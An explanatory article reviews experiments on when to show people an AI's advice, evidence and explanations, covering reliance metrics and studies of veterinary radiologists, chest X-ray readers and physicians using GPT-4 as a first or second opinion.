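# When to Show People an AI's Advice, Evidence and Explanations: Effects on Accuracy and Reliance

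## What the workflows vary and how their effects are measured

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI system supplies advice or information about a case and a person makes the final decision. Radiologists work this way when software marks suspicious areas on a scan, and so do fact-checkers who ask a language model whether a claim is true. One common reason to keep a person involved is that people and machines tend to make different mistakes, so each might catch some of the other's. How often that happens depends on the quality of the AI and the skill of the person. It may also depend on the interface, whose designer chooses what the person sees of the AI's work and when.

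### One hotel review, many interfaces

Suppose a traveller finds a glowing hotel review and wants to know whether a real guest wrote it. A browser tool that uses AI to classify reviews could display the AI's verdict, here "fake". It could add the AI's confidence, say 78%. It could give the AI's explanation for its verdict, either by highlighting the words that counted towards "fake" or in a few sentences of reasoning. Or it could display evidence, which is source material the traveller can inspect without the AI's interpretation, such as nine other five-star reviews that the same account posted in one week.

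A tool can offer advice, evidence or explanations without the others, though in practice one may reveal another. A traveller who sees half of a review highlighted in red can guess the tool's verdict even if the tool hides it.

Timing is a separate choice. In a one-step workflow, the traveller sees the review and the AI's output together and decides once. In a two-step workflow, the traveller records a first decision, then sees the output and may revise. Much of the research calls these workflows "concurrent" and "sequential". The tool could also wait for the traveller to press a button, so that only people who want advice get it. It could show a message only when its verdict differs from the traveller's first decision, but then the appearance of a message reveals the verdict. Or it could never show a particular ingredient. Each ingredient can have its own timing. For example, the evidence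 could appear at once, the verdict after a first decision, and the explanation on request. An experiment that compares such a combination with no AI at all cannot isolate the effect of any one part.

### The judge and the advisor

The two-step method comes from research on advice between people. *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (Sniezek and Buckley, 1995) introduced what psychologists now call the judge-advisor system. In the typical experiment, a "judge" forms an opinion, receives a recommendation from an "advisor" and gives a final answer. *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems* (Treffenstädt, 2017) explains that earlier research didn't fit someone who consults a doctor or a lawyer and then decides alone, because studies of group decisions mostly looked at members of equal standing and studies of individual decisions left other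 people out. Many later experiments replaced the live advisor with computer-generated numbers or estimates from earlier participants, so the method needed little change to use an AI as the advisor.

For numerical questions the design gives a simple measure, the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

*Decline, Adopt, or Compromise* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2022) gives the example of a judge who first estimates 150, is advised 163 and settles on 155. The judge has moved 5 of the 13 units towards the advice, so the weight given to the advice is 5/13, or 0.38. A weight of zero means the judge ignored the advice, and a weight of one means the judge adopted it outright. Average weights are commonly between 0.2 and 0.3, so people tend to stay closer to their own estimate than to the advice. Researchers call this egocentric discounting.

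On a yes-or-no question, people can't move part of the way towards the AI's answer. The traveller either stays with "genuine" or switches to "fake". Experimenters therefore measure the switch rate, which is the share of cases where a person's initial answer differs from the AI's and the person then adopts the AI's answer, out of all cases where the two initially differ.

### Counting who changed their mind

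In this literature, reliance means following the AI's verdict, which is only loosely related to saying that one trusts the AI. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' stated reliance on the system correlated at 0.425 with their tendency to follow its recommendations. That accounts for about 18% of the variation, so a questionnaire is a poor substitute for observing what people do. Participants who used the AI's explanations reported more reliance on it, while those who used the underlying evidence reported less. These are correlations, so the evidence may have made people warier, or wary people may have looked for evidence.

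The plainest behavioural measure is the agreement rate, the share of final decisions that match the AI's verdict. It ignores whether the AI was right. Researchers therefore distinguish overreliance, following the AI when it is wrong, from underreliance, rejecting it when it is right. Even these terms have two meanings in use. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found ten that judged reliance from the final decision alone, and another ten that also took the person's first decision into account. (The remaining two used a third scheme, which sorts all the outcomes by whether the AI's influence was beneficial or detrimental.) The two main ways of counting give different names to the same events:

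| First decision | AI's verdict | Final decision | Judged by final decision only | Judged by what the person changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | overreliance | not counted |
| wrong | wrong | right | appropriate | not counted |
| wrong | right | wrong | underreliance | underreliance |
| wrong | right | right | appropriate | correct reliance on the AI |
| right | wrong | wrong | overreliance | overreliance |
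| right | wrong | right | appropriate | correct self-reliance |
| right | right | wrong | underreliance | not counted |
| right | right | right | appropriate | not counted |

The last column follows Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), whose *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* measures appropriate reliance with two ratios. Relative AI reliance is how often the person switches to the AI's answer when they were first wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often the person keeps their own answer when they were first right and the AI was wrong. A person who scored 1 on both would switch exactly when they should.

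Both ratios need a recorded first decision, which a one-step workflow does not produce. In an invented example, the AI classifies 100 reviews wrongly. A traveller working alone would misjudge 40 of them and get 60 right, but after seeing the AI's verdict switches to the wrong answer on 15 of those 60. The final decisions match the AI on 55 reviews, so a one-step study would report overreliance of 55%, although the AI changed only 15 answers. The two figures differ because, on a question with two possible answers, everybody who errs on these reviews agrees with the AI, including people who never saw its verdict. Relative self-reliance is 45 out of 60, or 75%, and is a fairer measure of the AI's influence.

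A one-step study can partly make up for this with a control group that works without the AI. If unaided people get 60 of those 100 reviews right and people with the AI get 45, the AI lowered accuracy by a net 15 percentage points. The comparison doesn't show whether the AI led some people away from right answers while prompting others to look again. Tejeda and colleagues (2022) built a statistical model that infers people's hidden first leanings from one-step data, according to *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025). Most researchers instead ask people for their first answers, and 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used two or more steps.

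Both ratios exclude cases in which the first decision and the AI's verdict agree. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also notes that in these cases nobody can infer from the final answer whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. The ratios therefore don't measure whether an AI that confirms a wrong first answer stops the traveller from checking further.

The ratios can also mislead when read separately. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether each of 16 hotel reviews was genuine or deceptive. Participants judged the plain text, then saw an AI's verdict, and half of them also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced the verdict. Without highlighting, relative self-reliance was 72%, which the researchers took as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice. But this means participants switched to a wrong verdict 28% of the time, and they switched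 to a right one only 30% of the time (their relative AI reliance). Because they switched about equally often whether the AI was right or wrong, the 72% may mostly reflect a general reluctance to switch. With highlighting, they switched to right verdicts 39% of the time and wrong ones 31%, which looks more like an ability to tell good advice from bad, although the rise in relative AI reliance only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.05).

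Asking people for a first decision before they see the AI's advice is a way to measure reliance, but it may also change reliance. Many of the later cases depend on comparing this two-step workflow with a one-step workflow. The ratios can't be used for that comparison, because relative AI reliance can't be computed for a group that makes no first decision. Both groups do make a final decision, so experimenters can compare the accuracy of those decisions separately for when the AI was right and when it was wrong.

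### When more reliance helps

Let a be the AI's accuracy, the share of cases on which it is right. Let c be the accuracy of the person with the AI (the "team") on those cases, and w the team's accuracy on the cases where the AI is wrong. The team's overall accuracy T is then

T = a·c + (1 − a)·w

This is bookkeeping and holds for any workflow. Schoeffer and colleagues write the same sum, for yes-or-no decisions, as correct adherence plus correct overrides.

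In an invented example with two designs, a person working alone scores 70%, and for simplicity this holds both where the AI is right and where it is wrong. People follow the AI readily under design A and more selectively under design B.

| | c | w | T if the AI is right 80% of the time | T if the AI is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 0.70 | 0.70 | 70% | 70% |
| Design A | 0.95 | 0.30 | 82% | 69% |
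| Design B | 0.85 | 0.60 | 80% | 75% |

With the better AI, design A gives an overall accuracy of 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.82. Compared with working alone, A adds 25 points of accuracy where the AI is right and removes 40 where it is wrong. This is a net gain of 12 points when the AI is right 80% of the time, but a net loss of 1 point when it is right 60% of the time, so the person would then do better without the AI. The two designs are equally accurate when the AI is right 75% of the time.

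People agree with the AI more often under A in both columns. On a yes-or-no question, they agree 90% of the time rather than 76% with the better AI, and 85% rather than 67% with the worse one. More reliance can therefore raise or lower accuracy, so showing that a design made people follow the AI more does not show that it helped.

The example converts into the earlier ratios if we also assume that people never abandon an answer the AI has confirmed. Design A then has a relative AI reliance of 83% and a relative self-reliance of 43%, while design B has 50% and 86%. People under B are better at telling right verdicts from wrong ones, since they switch 36 points more often for right verdicts than for wrong ones, compared with 26 points under A. But A still leads to higher accuracy when the AI is accurate enough. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates how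 often people follow the AI from how well they distinguish good advice from bad. It compares their results with the best accuracy anyone could reach by combining the person's own prediction with the AI's recommendation.

Overall accuracy can also hide this distinction. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine an AI that is right in seven of ten cases and a person who follows it at random half the time, and so scores 50%. With one change to the interface, the person follows the AI in only three cases, all of which it got right, and overrides its three errors and four of its right answers. With another change, the person follows the AI in nine cases and overrides one right answer. Both changes raise accuracy to 60%, so an experimenter who looked only at accuracy would call them equally good, even though the person catches the AI's errors only with the first.

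The results of *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) show why it is useful to report responses to right and wrong advice separately. Adding written explanations to an AI's advice raised the share of appropriate responses by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%), and the effect of explanations on following the AI did not measurably differ between right and wrong advice. The experiment therefore gives no good evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

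Some researchers aim to reduce underreliance without an equal rise in overreliance. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) sets this aim for explanations shown when a user's trust is low. How good the aim is depends on how often the AI is right. In the invented example, a 10-point rise in the switch rate for both right and wrong verdicts raises accuracy by one point when the AI is right 80% of the time and lowers it by one point when the AI is right 60% of the time. An experiment's results therefore also depend on the share of its cases that the AI gets right. Schemmer and colleagues' AI was 86% accurate on hotel reviews in general, but they chose the 16 reviews so that it was right on eight and wrong on eight. In the group without highlighting, participants' accuracy fell from 55.5% before the advice to 53.9% after it. With the AI's ordinary share of errors, the same switching behaviour would probably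 have raised their accuracy.

Extending this kind of projection far would be risky, because c and w may change when a changes. Schoeffer and colleagues cite experiments in which people relied too much on highly skilled AI agents and too little on weaker ones.

Complementarity is a stricter standard than beating the unaided person, because it requires the person and the AI together to be more accurate than either is alone. With the 80% AI, design A meets it and design B only equals the AI. With the 60% AI, B meets it and A falls below the unaided person. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that the standard is purely relative, so an unskilled person and an inaccurate AI can meet it by being less bad together. It also ignores the size of the gain and the time and effort the gain requires. Schemmer and colleagues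 define appropriate reliance as whatever pattern of switching and staying achieves complementarity. Ferrario and colleagues separate the two concepts because they define reliance as choosing between the person's answer and the AI's, whereas a team may also reach an answer that neither proposed. Pooled results suggest that complementarity is uncommon, so the case for most designs must rest on a less strict comparison.

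### Two expectations about order

Anchoring means that people's later judgments tend to stay close to the first answer they see or give. It supports two opposing predictions about when to show the AI's verdict.

One prediction is that an early verdict anchors people to the AI. For example, a traveller who sees "fake" before reading a review will look for signs of fakery and find some. If so, a one-step workflow lowers w, and designers should withhold the verdict until the person has committed to an answer. This concern motivates much of the work on cognitive forcing, which uses designs that make people think about a case before they can accept the AI's verdict.

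*Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?* (Collins, 2025) examines an influential attempt by Rastogi and colleagues (2022) to demonstrate the effect. Online workers predicted whether students would pass a class while seeing an AI's prediction. The researchers told them that the AI was 85% accurate but reversed some of its predictions, so it was right on only 58% of the test cases. Workers who had 25 seconds per case went against the reversed predictions more often than workers who had less time, as one would expect if people need time to move away from an anchor. Collins objects to calling this "bias", since following an AI is a reasonable response to being told that it is 85% accurate. Collins also observes that in the researchers' second experiment, whatever made workers less likely to follow wrong predictions (raising w) also made them less likely to follow right ones (lowering c), and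 overall accuracy hardly changed. Neither experiment varied whether people committed to an answer before seeing the AI's prediction, so neither shows whether that order matters.

The opposite prediction is that committing to an answer early makes people stick to it. After putting down "genuine", the traveller defends that answer even against good advice. A two-step workflow would then lower c. Schoeffer and colleagues mention this risk as one reason for preferring to study one-step decisions.

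In a judge-advisor experiment, *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions* (Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel, 2012) had students estimate the calories in various foods with the help of other people's estimates. Some students knew the food, wrote down their own estimate and then saw five others. The rest saw six estimates for a food identified only by a letter, so they could not form an opinion of their own. Students who knew the food kept their first estimate 52.5% of the time. Knowing the food made students worse at using the advice, as their final answers missed by 76 calories on average, compared with 66 for students who didn't know it.

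This supports the second prediction less than it first appears to. In a follow-up, the informed students saw the food and the advice together and never wrote down a first estimate, and they did just as badly (76 against 66 again). Having an opinion seems to have been enough to cause the problem, whether or not the experimenter asked for it. If that carries over to AI advice, a one-step workflow wouldn't avoid the problem, because people who can see the case will form a view of it anyway. Designers can't copy the blindfold either, since the person is there to look at the case. Anchoring also may not be the mechanism. Treffenstädt notes that studies able to compare the explanations for egocentric discounting have favoured two others: people know the reasons for their own opinion but not the advisor's, or they overrate their own judgment. If the problem is that people don't know the advisor's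 reasons, showing an explanation or the evidence might do more to help people give up a wrong first answer than changing the order would.

If both predictions are true, moving the verdict from before the person's decision to after it would raise w and lower c, much like going from design A to design B, and the better order would depend on how often the AI is right. Both predictions could also be false, or the effects could be too small to matter outside a laboratory. To distinguish these possibilities, an experiment must give comparable people the same cases and the same AI, change only when the verdict appears, and report accuracy separately for the AI's right and wrong answers.

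## Veterinary X-rays: AI findings shown with the image or after a first reading

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) reports an early test of this kind with experts. Nineteen veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars read the same 40 X-rays of dogs with help from the same AI. Eleven used a one-step workflow and eight used a two-step workflow. The earlier comparisons the paper cites used lay participants, but at least one other earlier comparison used experts. Health Imaging's *Is a sequential or independent decision-support AI workflow more effective?* describes three radiologists who read 500 breast ultrasound images using both workflows.

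### What each group saw

A radiographic finding is a feature of an X-ray that may point to disease, such as fluid around the lungs. For each X-ray, the veterinary radiologists considered 33 possible findings. They estimated how likely each finding was, marked it present or absent, and noted whether they would want a colleague's opinion. Every finding was set to 0% and "no" by default, so a radiologist who changed nothing recorded none of the findings as present.

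The AI gave its percentage confidence that each finding was present. At 60% or more, a red triangle also appeared beside the finding and beside its category in the navigation bar. The AI classified findings with a triangle as present and the rest as absent. One-step readers saw the percentages and triangles from the start. Two-step readers filled in the form, clicked a button to reveal these, and could then change their answers.

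The researchers based the correct answers on earlier labels from 10 to 13 other radiologists per X-ray. A finding counted as present if at least half of these radiologists had marked it. The researchers favoured X-rays on which the radiologists disagreed, because hard cases leave more room for the AI to influence people. By this standard, 91 of the 1,320 possible findings (40 × 33), or 7%, were present, while the AI flagged 11%.

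### The jump at 60%

The final answers of one-step readers matched the AI's verdict on 91% of findings, compared with 89% for two-step readers. A radiologist who left every form blank would also have matched the AI on 89%, because it flagged so few findings. Agreement on the flagged findings is therefore more informative. One-step readers marked 71% of them as present, and two-step readers marked 65%.

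These gaps are weak evidence by themselves. Before analysing the data, the researchers estimated they had about a 60% chance of detecting a one-point difference in agreement. They used one-sided tests and accepted p-values up to 0.1. The p-values were 0.04 for overall agreement and 0.07 for flagged findings, and ordinary two-sided tests would roughly double them.

Better evidence comes from findings close to the 60% threshold. A finding to which the AI gives 61% is barely more likely to be present than one to which it gives 59%. A radiologist who used only the X-ray and the percentage would therefore mark the two about equally often. But the flag appears abruptly at 60%, so an abrupt rise in how often people mark findings present suggests that they are responding to the flag. Economists use the same reasoning, under the name regression discontinuity, to study rules with sharp cut-offs. Fogliato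 and colleagues estimated a jump of 0.24 (24 percentage points) for one-step readers and 0.11 for two-step readers, and the difference between the jumps was statistically significant (p < 0.01). The raw shares of findings marked present show a similar pattern:

| AI's confidence | Flag shown | One-step readers | Two-step readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55–59% | no | 20% | 25% |
| 60–65% | yes | 48% | 40% |
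| Difference | | 28 points | 15 points |

The flag probably doesn't explain all of the two-step jump, because these radiologists changed very few answers after seeing it. Forty X-rays can't include many findings close to the threshold, and those just above it may have happened to be easier to see than those just below. Both groups read the same X-rays, so any such difference would affect them equally. The extra 13 points among one-step readers are therefore a better estimate of the effect of showing the flag early.

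This makes the jump good evidence of anchoring. Collins's objection that following an accurate AI is reasonable doesn't apply here, because the AI's confidence hardly changes at the threshold, so there is little new information to justify a different answer. The flag may still have worked partly by drawing attention, since people with 33 boxes to check may look harder wherever they see a red triangle and then find something real. The researchers acknowledge that removing the flags from the navigation bar might change the results.

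Showing the flags early made little difference for critical findings, which need immediate care. One-step readers marked 67% of flagged critical findings as present and two-step readers marked 65%, whereas for non-critical findings the figures were 76% and 65%. The researchers suggest that radiologists put more effort into critical findings. The effect of early flags also seems to depend on difficulty. The lead radiologist had classified findings by whether they often need a second opinion, have a vague definition, or are common and easy to overlook. When this classification suggested that experts would disagree about a finding, readers accepted 73% of flags in the one-step workflow and 64% in the two-step workflow. For the other findings, there was almost no gap. The researchers chose these breakdowns after seeing their main results, so a new experiment is needed to confirm the patterns.

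### Few changes after the first reading

The eight readers who saw the AI's findings after a first reading made 10,560 first judgments and changed only 70 of them. In 47 cases they added a finding that the AI had flagged, and in 18 they removed one that it had not flagged. The changes amount to about 5% of the findings on which their first answer differed from the AI's. In Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review experiment, lay participants without highlighting switched in nearly 30% of their disagreements with the AI.

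By the majority-vote standard, these radiologists would often have been more accurate if they had switched to the AI's answer. Two-step readers' final answers differed from the AI's on 11% of findings and were 4 percentage points less accurate overall than the AI's. When a reader and the AI disagree about whether a finding is present, exactly one of them is right, so the AI must have been right on about 7.5 of those 11 percentage points and the readers on about 3.5. That means the AI was right in roughly two-thirds of the remaining disagreements. The same calculation gives about two-thirds for one-step readers, who disagreed with the AI less often but seem to have been no better at choosing when to disagree.

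Two-step readers rarely changed their answers, which fits the prediction that committing to an answer makes people stick to it, but other causes are possible. Fogliato and colleagues point to the effort of reopening an analysis they had just finished, and these readers often spent little time on the AI's output. Some participants also thought the AI was often inaccurate. And the radiologists knew that no animal's treatment depended on their answers, so they had less reason to go back over a long form.

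The order seemed to matter here, since radiologists who saw the flags from the start followed them more. In the calorie experiment, writing down an estimate before seeing the advice made no difference. The results may differ because reading an X-ray takes minutes, so an early flag can influence a judgment that is still forming, while most people have some idea of a food's calories as soon as they see it.

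### Accuracy when the AI was right and when it was wrong

The extra agreement in the one-step workflow brought little or no extra accuracy:

| | AI alone | One-step readers | Two-step readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94% | 91% | 90% |
| Present findings missed | 18% | 16% | 17% |
| Absent findings marked present | 6% | 8% | 9% |
| Marked findings that were present | 52% | 42% | 39% |

None of the differences between the two groups was statistically significant. The AI alone was more accurate than either group, mainly because it raised fewer false alarms, so neither group achieved complementarity. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of performance here because 93% of the findings were absent. A radiologist who never marked anything would have been more accurate than both groups while missing every sign of disease.

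The experiment had no group without AI, but the two-step readers' first answers are a close substitute. These readers changed only 70 of 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's findings, which can have moved their accuracy by at most 0.7 percentage points, so their first answers must also have been about 90% accurate. One-step readers' accuracy was about one point higher than that of these nearly unaided readings, which could easily reflect a difference in skill between two small groups. The researchers had balanced the groups for experience and for previous work labelling X-rays, but five of the 24 radiologists they selected did not complete the task. On critical findings, one-step readers were 94% accurate and two-step readers 92%, although the two groups accepted the AI's flags almost equally often. This difference may also reflect who was in each group.

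Fogliato and colleagues also found that when the AI was right, one-step readers were 96% accurate and two-step readers 94%. When it was wrong, one-step readers were 62% accurate and two-step readers 66%. This pattern resembles designs A and B in the invented example. The one-step workflow gains 2 points when the AI is right and loses 4 when it is wrong, so it is more accurate overall if the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time, and this AI was right far more often than that.

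The estimate of harm is uncertain, however, because the standard errors on the 62% and 66% are 2 and 4 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. Where the AI was right, the benefit unexpectedly came from one-step readers raising fewer false alarms (4% versus 6%). They missed slightly more of the findings that were present (11% versus 8%).

A more serious problem is that this split covers only findings on which the researchers expected radiologists to agree. The restriction was reasonable, because the radiologists who supplied the correct answers had a Fleiss' kappa of 0.44, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When experts are divided, a reading that goes against the majority vote may be right. But the two groups accepted flags about equally often on the findings expected to be clear-cut. Early flags did influence people on the ambiguous findings,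 where the experiment can't reliably show whether they led people towards the correct answer. One-step readers also agreed more with one another (a kappa of 0.55, against 0.49), but people who follow the same flags will agree more even when the flags are wrong.

### Second opinions, time and usefulness

An AI can also affect accuracy by prompting a radiologist to consult someone else, which the final answers in this experiment would not capture. Participants said they would seek a second opinion on only about 1% of findings. When they had marked a finding that the AI had not flagged, the rate was 11% for one-step readers and 6% for two-step readers, and for critical findings of this kind it was 22% and 9%. This suggests that one-step readers took disagreement with the AI more seriously, even when they kept their own answer. When readers agreed with a flag, one-step readers wanted a second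 opinion on 1% of findings and two-step readers on 3%, so a flag that matches a reader's mistake might also discourage checking. These rates are imprecise, with standard errors of 6 to 7 points for critical findings, and some participants never asked for a second opinion.

The researchers expected the two-step workflow to take longer, but it did not appear to. The median time per X-ray was 152 seconds for one-step readers and 139 for two-step readers, and the averages were 189 and 191 seconds respectively. Individual radiologists' averages ranged from just over one minute to more than six, so a sample this small could miss a substantial difference.

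Two-step readers nonetheless felt that the AI helped less with their speed, rating that help 2.5 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.2 among one-step readers. Two-step readers called the AI useful on 17% of X-rays, compared with 36% for one-step readers (p = 0.11), and the gap widened from under 10 percentage points on the first five X-rays to as much as 30 on the last five. A company choosing between the workflows might care about this, since people may stop looking at a tool they find useless. But these ratings are poor evidence that the one-step workflow worked better, because accuracy differed so little.

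### Human radiologists who read each case again

Experts sometimes use an AI's advice even after recording their own view. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment in which 227 radiologists estimated the probability of various conditions from human chest X-rays. In one part, 35 radiologists read 50 cases without AI and then read them all again with it. On the second reading, the average distance between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by about 4.6 percentage points. In the part where radiologists read each case only once, either with or without AI, the distance was 4.0 points smaller with AI. The two reductions were not measurably different.

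The results differ from those of the veterinary radiologists partly because of how they were measured, since a shift of a few points in a probability will seldom turn a "no" into a "yes". Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, also points out that the second reading combined access to the AI with another look at the case, so the AI may not account for all of any change. Moving towards the AI did not help much either. In Martin's re-analysis of all 227 radiologists, accuracy was 90.1% without AI and 90.6% with it. Agarwal and colleagues found no average improvement in diagnostic quality, although the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists.

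How a two-step workflow asks for the second answer may still matter. The veterinary radiologists could leave their completed form as it was, whereas the radiologists in the other X-ray experiment had to give every answer again. Asking for a fresh second reading might make people more likely to reconsider than letting them amend a finished one, but neither experiment compared the two. Physicians in the next case also revised their first diagnoses after seeing an AI's, and breast-screening systems that show AI prompts after the radiologist's own reading depend on people being willing to reconsider.

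## Physicians' diagnoses: AI as first or second opinion

Unlike the veterinary radiologists, who worked through a fixed list of findings, physicians diagnosing a patient must think of the possible diseases themselves, so an AI can also help by naming one they have missed. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested AI as a first and as a second opinion on this kind of task. Seventy US physicians diagnosed patients from written descriptions with a customised version of OpenAI's language model GPT-4. In either order, they scored higher with the AI than without it. Those who saw the AI's analysis first did slightly better overall than those who saw it second, and clearly better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

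### Two ways to use the same AI

In an earlier trial by the same research group, physicians given an ordinary language model diagnosed no better than colleagues without it, and significantly worse than the model alone. One proposed explanation was that physicians lacked practice in prompting, so Everett and colleagues wrote standing instructions for GPT-4 to list five possible diagnoses, ranked by likelihood, and seven next steps, such as tests to order. The AI then produced a table that showed whether each diagnosis came from the physician, the AI or both, and briefly gave the evidence for and against it. Physicians could question the AI about any of this before submitting their final answers.

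In the AI-first group, physicians used a one-step workflow: they pasted the case into the AI at the start and could see its analysis while they formed their own. In the AI-second group, physicians first wrote down their answers using ordinary references such as PubMed or Google. They then pasted the case and their answers into the AI, read its output, and kept or revised their answers. AI-second physicians also received the synthesis straight after the AI's analysis, while it was optional for AI-first physicians. The trial therefore compares two workflows that differ mainly, but not only, in order.

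The cases came from real patients and had never been published, so GPT-4 can't have been trained on them. Each physician had an hour to complete up to six cases. For each case, they proposed up to three diagnoses, gave the findings for and against each, chose a final diagnosis and suggested up to three next steps. Two physicians graded every response on a 19-point scale without knowing whether it came from a person or the AI, or which group the person was in. The final diagnosis and next steps, which the researchers call "clinically actionable decisions", were worth only 4 of the 19 points, and most of the score came from naming plausible diseases and arguing sensibly for and against them.

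### Scores and time

| | First answers, no AI | AI second | AI first | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 43 | the same 43 | 27 | none |
| Cases graded | 146 | 146 | 108 | 30 |
| Mean overall score | 75% | 82% | 85% | 87% |

The trial's abstract reports a score of 90% for the AI alone, which appears to be its median of 89.5%, rounded up. The physicians' scores are means, so the AI's mean of 87% is the right comparison. Neither group outscored the AI, although the gaps are small enough to be due to chance. The 87% may also slightly understate the AI's performance, because the graders counted only the first three of its seven next steps and nobody had told it to put the best ones first.

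Answers in the AI-first group scored 9.9 points higher than those physicians gave without AI (95% confidence interval 4.7 to 15), and answers in the AI-second group scored 6.8 points higher (4.0 to 9.6). Much of the improvement came from a drop in very poor answers.

The AI-first group scored 3.0 points higher than the AI-second group, with a confidence interval from 1.7 points in favour of AI second to 7.6 in favour of AI first. Everett and colleagues had planned for enough cases to detect a difference of 10 points, which is more than the AI-second group gained from the AI. The trial could therefore easily have missed an important effect of order, and the unequal group sizes made its estimate less precise. The sizes probably differed because the researchers assigned whole sessions of up to five physicians to a workflow. Their analysis allowed for differences between physicians but not between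 sessions. The groups also differed in where they worked, with more than half of the AI-first physicians at one Boston hospital, compared with about a third of the AI-second physicians.

On the final diagnosis and next steps, AI-first physicians scored 8.9 percentage points higher (1.1 to 16, p = 0.026), while on the rest of the task the groups were less than half a point apart. Because these decisions would affect a patient, this result is the trial's best argument for showing the AI's analysis early, though a modest one. On a four-point scale, the difference is about a third of a point per case. It was also one of several secondary outcomes, any of which could have reached statistical significance by chance. The researchers used a simple t-test on individual cases, which ignores that each physician contributed several, so the true uncertainty is probably wider than the interval suggests.

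AI-first physicians took 631 seconds per case on average and AI-second physicians took 688, a gap that could be due to chance (p = 0.11). Six AI-second physicians did not follow the instructions on every case, and some of them pasted in the case without their own answers. When the researchers left these six out, the gap grew to 92 seconds and became statistically significant, but excluding people from only one group undoes some of the benefit of randomisation. An extra minute or so is still plausible, since AI-second physicians had to complete the whole case once before they saw any of the AI's work.

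About 95% of physicians in each workflow group said they would use the tool in their daily work, so there was no sign of the gap in perceived usefulness that Fogliato and colleagues found. However, these physicians had volunteered for a study of AI, and 91% were open to using it for complex cases before they started.

### From first answers to final ones

Physicians in the AI-second group, who saw the AI's advice after giving their own answers, changed those answers often, unlike the veterinary radiologists, who almost never did. Even the 14 of the 43 who typed nothing to the AI beyond the required case and answers all changed something. Scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, by a total of 102 points, and fell in 12, by a total of 13. Eight cases went from zero to full marks, and 11 of the 12 that fell lost a single point.

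The 12 cases matter because in a hospital each would be a patient whose physician had a better plan before consulting the AI. But Everett and colleagues do not report whether the AI was wrong in those cases, and some of the one-point changes, up or down, may reflect only how the graders marked two similar answers. The trial does not separate any cases by whether the AI was right, so it can't show whether either order helped physicians tell good advice from bad. The 12 cases also aren't evidence against showing the AI second in particular, because physicians who saw the AI first recorded no earlier answers to compare with their final ones.

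The 75% baseline also comes from these same first answers, because no group worked without AI throughout. As with the repeated chest X-ray readings, the AI-second group's gain may therefore come partly from a second look at the case. The AI-first group's gain is measured by comparing its 27 physicians with 43 others, who may have been more or less skilled. Physicians who knew that a second attempt was coming might also have put less effort into the first. That last concern seems minor, since physicians in the earlier trial, who used the same cases and conventional resources, had a median score of 74%.

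Everett and colleagues credit their customised workflow with succeeding where the ordinary language model had failed. They point out that the AI alone had scored about as well in the earlier trial (a median of 92%), so a better model can't be the reason. But the physicians also had more experience with AI, as only 8% had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial. A facilitator also showed everyone how to paste the whole case into the AI, and that alone may have been enough to get a good answer. A group with ordinary GPT-4 and the same demonstration would have shown how much the synthesis and critiques added.

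### A second opinion that has read the first

The term "second opinion" suggests a view formed separately from the first. Everett and colleagues tried to ensure this by instructing GPT-4 to analyse each case before considering the physician's answers. But during the sessions, the facilitator noticed that GPT-4's analyses looked a lot like what physicians had just pasted in.

The researchers checked a random sample of 58 cases, half from each group. In the AI-second group, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 14 of 29 cases (48%). To estimate how much overlap to expect by coincidence, they compared the AI's lists from the AI-first group, where it had received only the case, with diagnoses that AI-second physicians had written for the same case. All three appeared in just 1 of 29 (3%). The sample covers only two of the six patient cases, and the researchers devised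 the check after the trial, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

The instruction probably failed because a language model generates its text from everything in its input, including a list of diagnoses it has been told to ignore. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) found the same effect on a larger scale in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*. They ran GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, on the trial's data. They also gave eight models at various settings, 21 combinations in all, 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, first each case alone and then with an expert's diagnoses and next steps attached.

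| Share of cases with full overlap (trial sample) or at least three shared items (other rows) | AI received only the case | AI also received a physician's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trial sample, diagnoses | 3% | 48% |
| Trial sample, next steps | 24% | 52% |
| Trial data with GPT-4o, diagnoses | 8% | 79% |
| Trial data with GPT-4o, next steps | 13% | 75% |
| Journal cases, diagnoses | 66% | 94% |
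| Journal cases, next steps | 20% | 54% |

Some of this overlap is harmless. In the trial, GPT-4 listed five diagnoses and physicians only three, so the AI could repeat all of a physician's diagnoses and still add two of its own. If the physician's diagnoses were good, repeating them may even have improved the AI's list. But when the AI repeats a physician's diagnosis, its agreement is weaker evidence that the diagnosis is correct.

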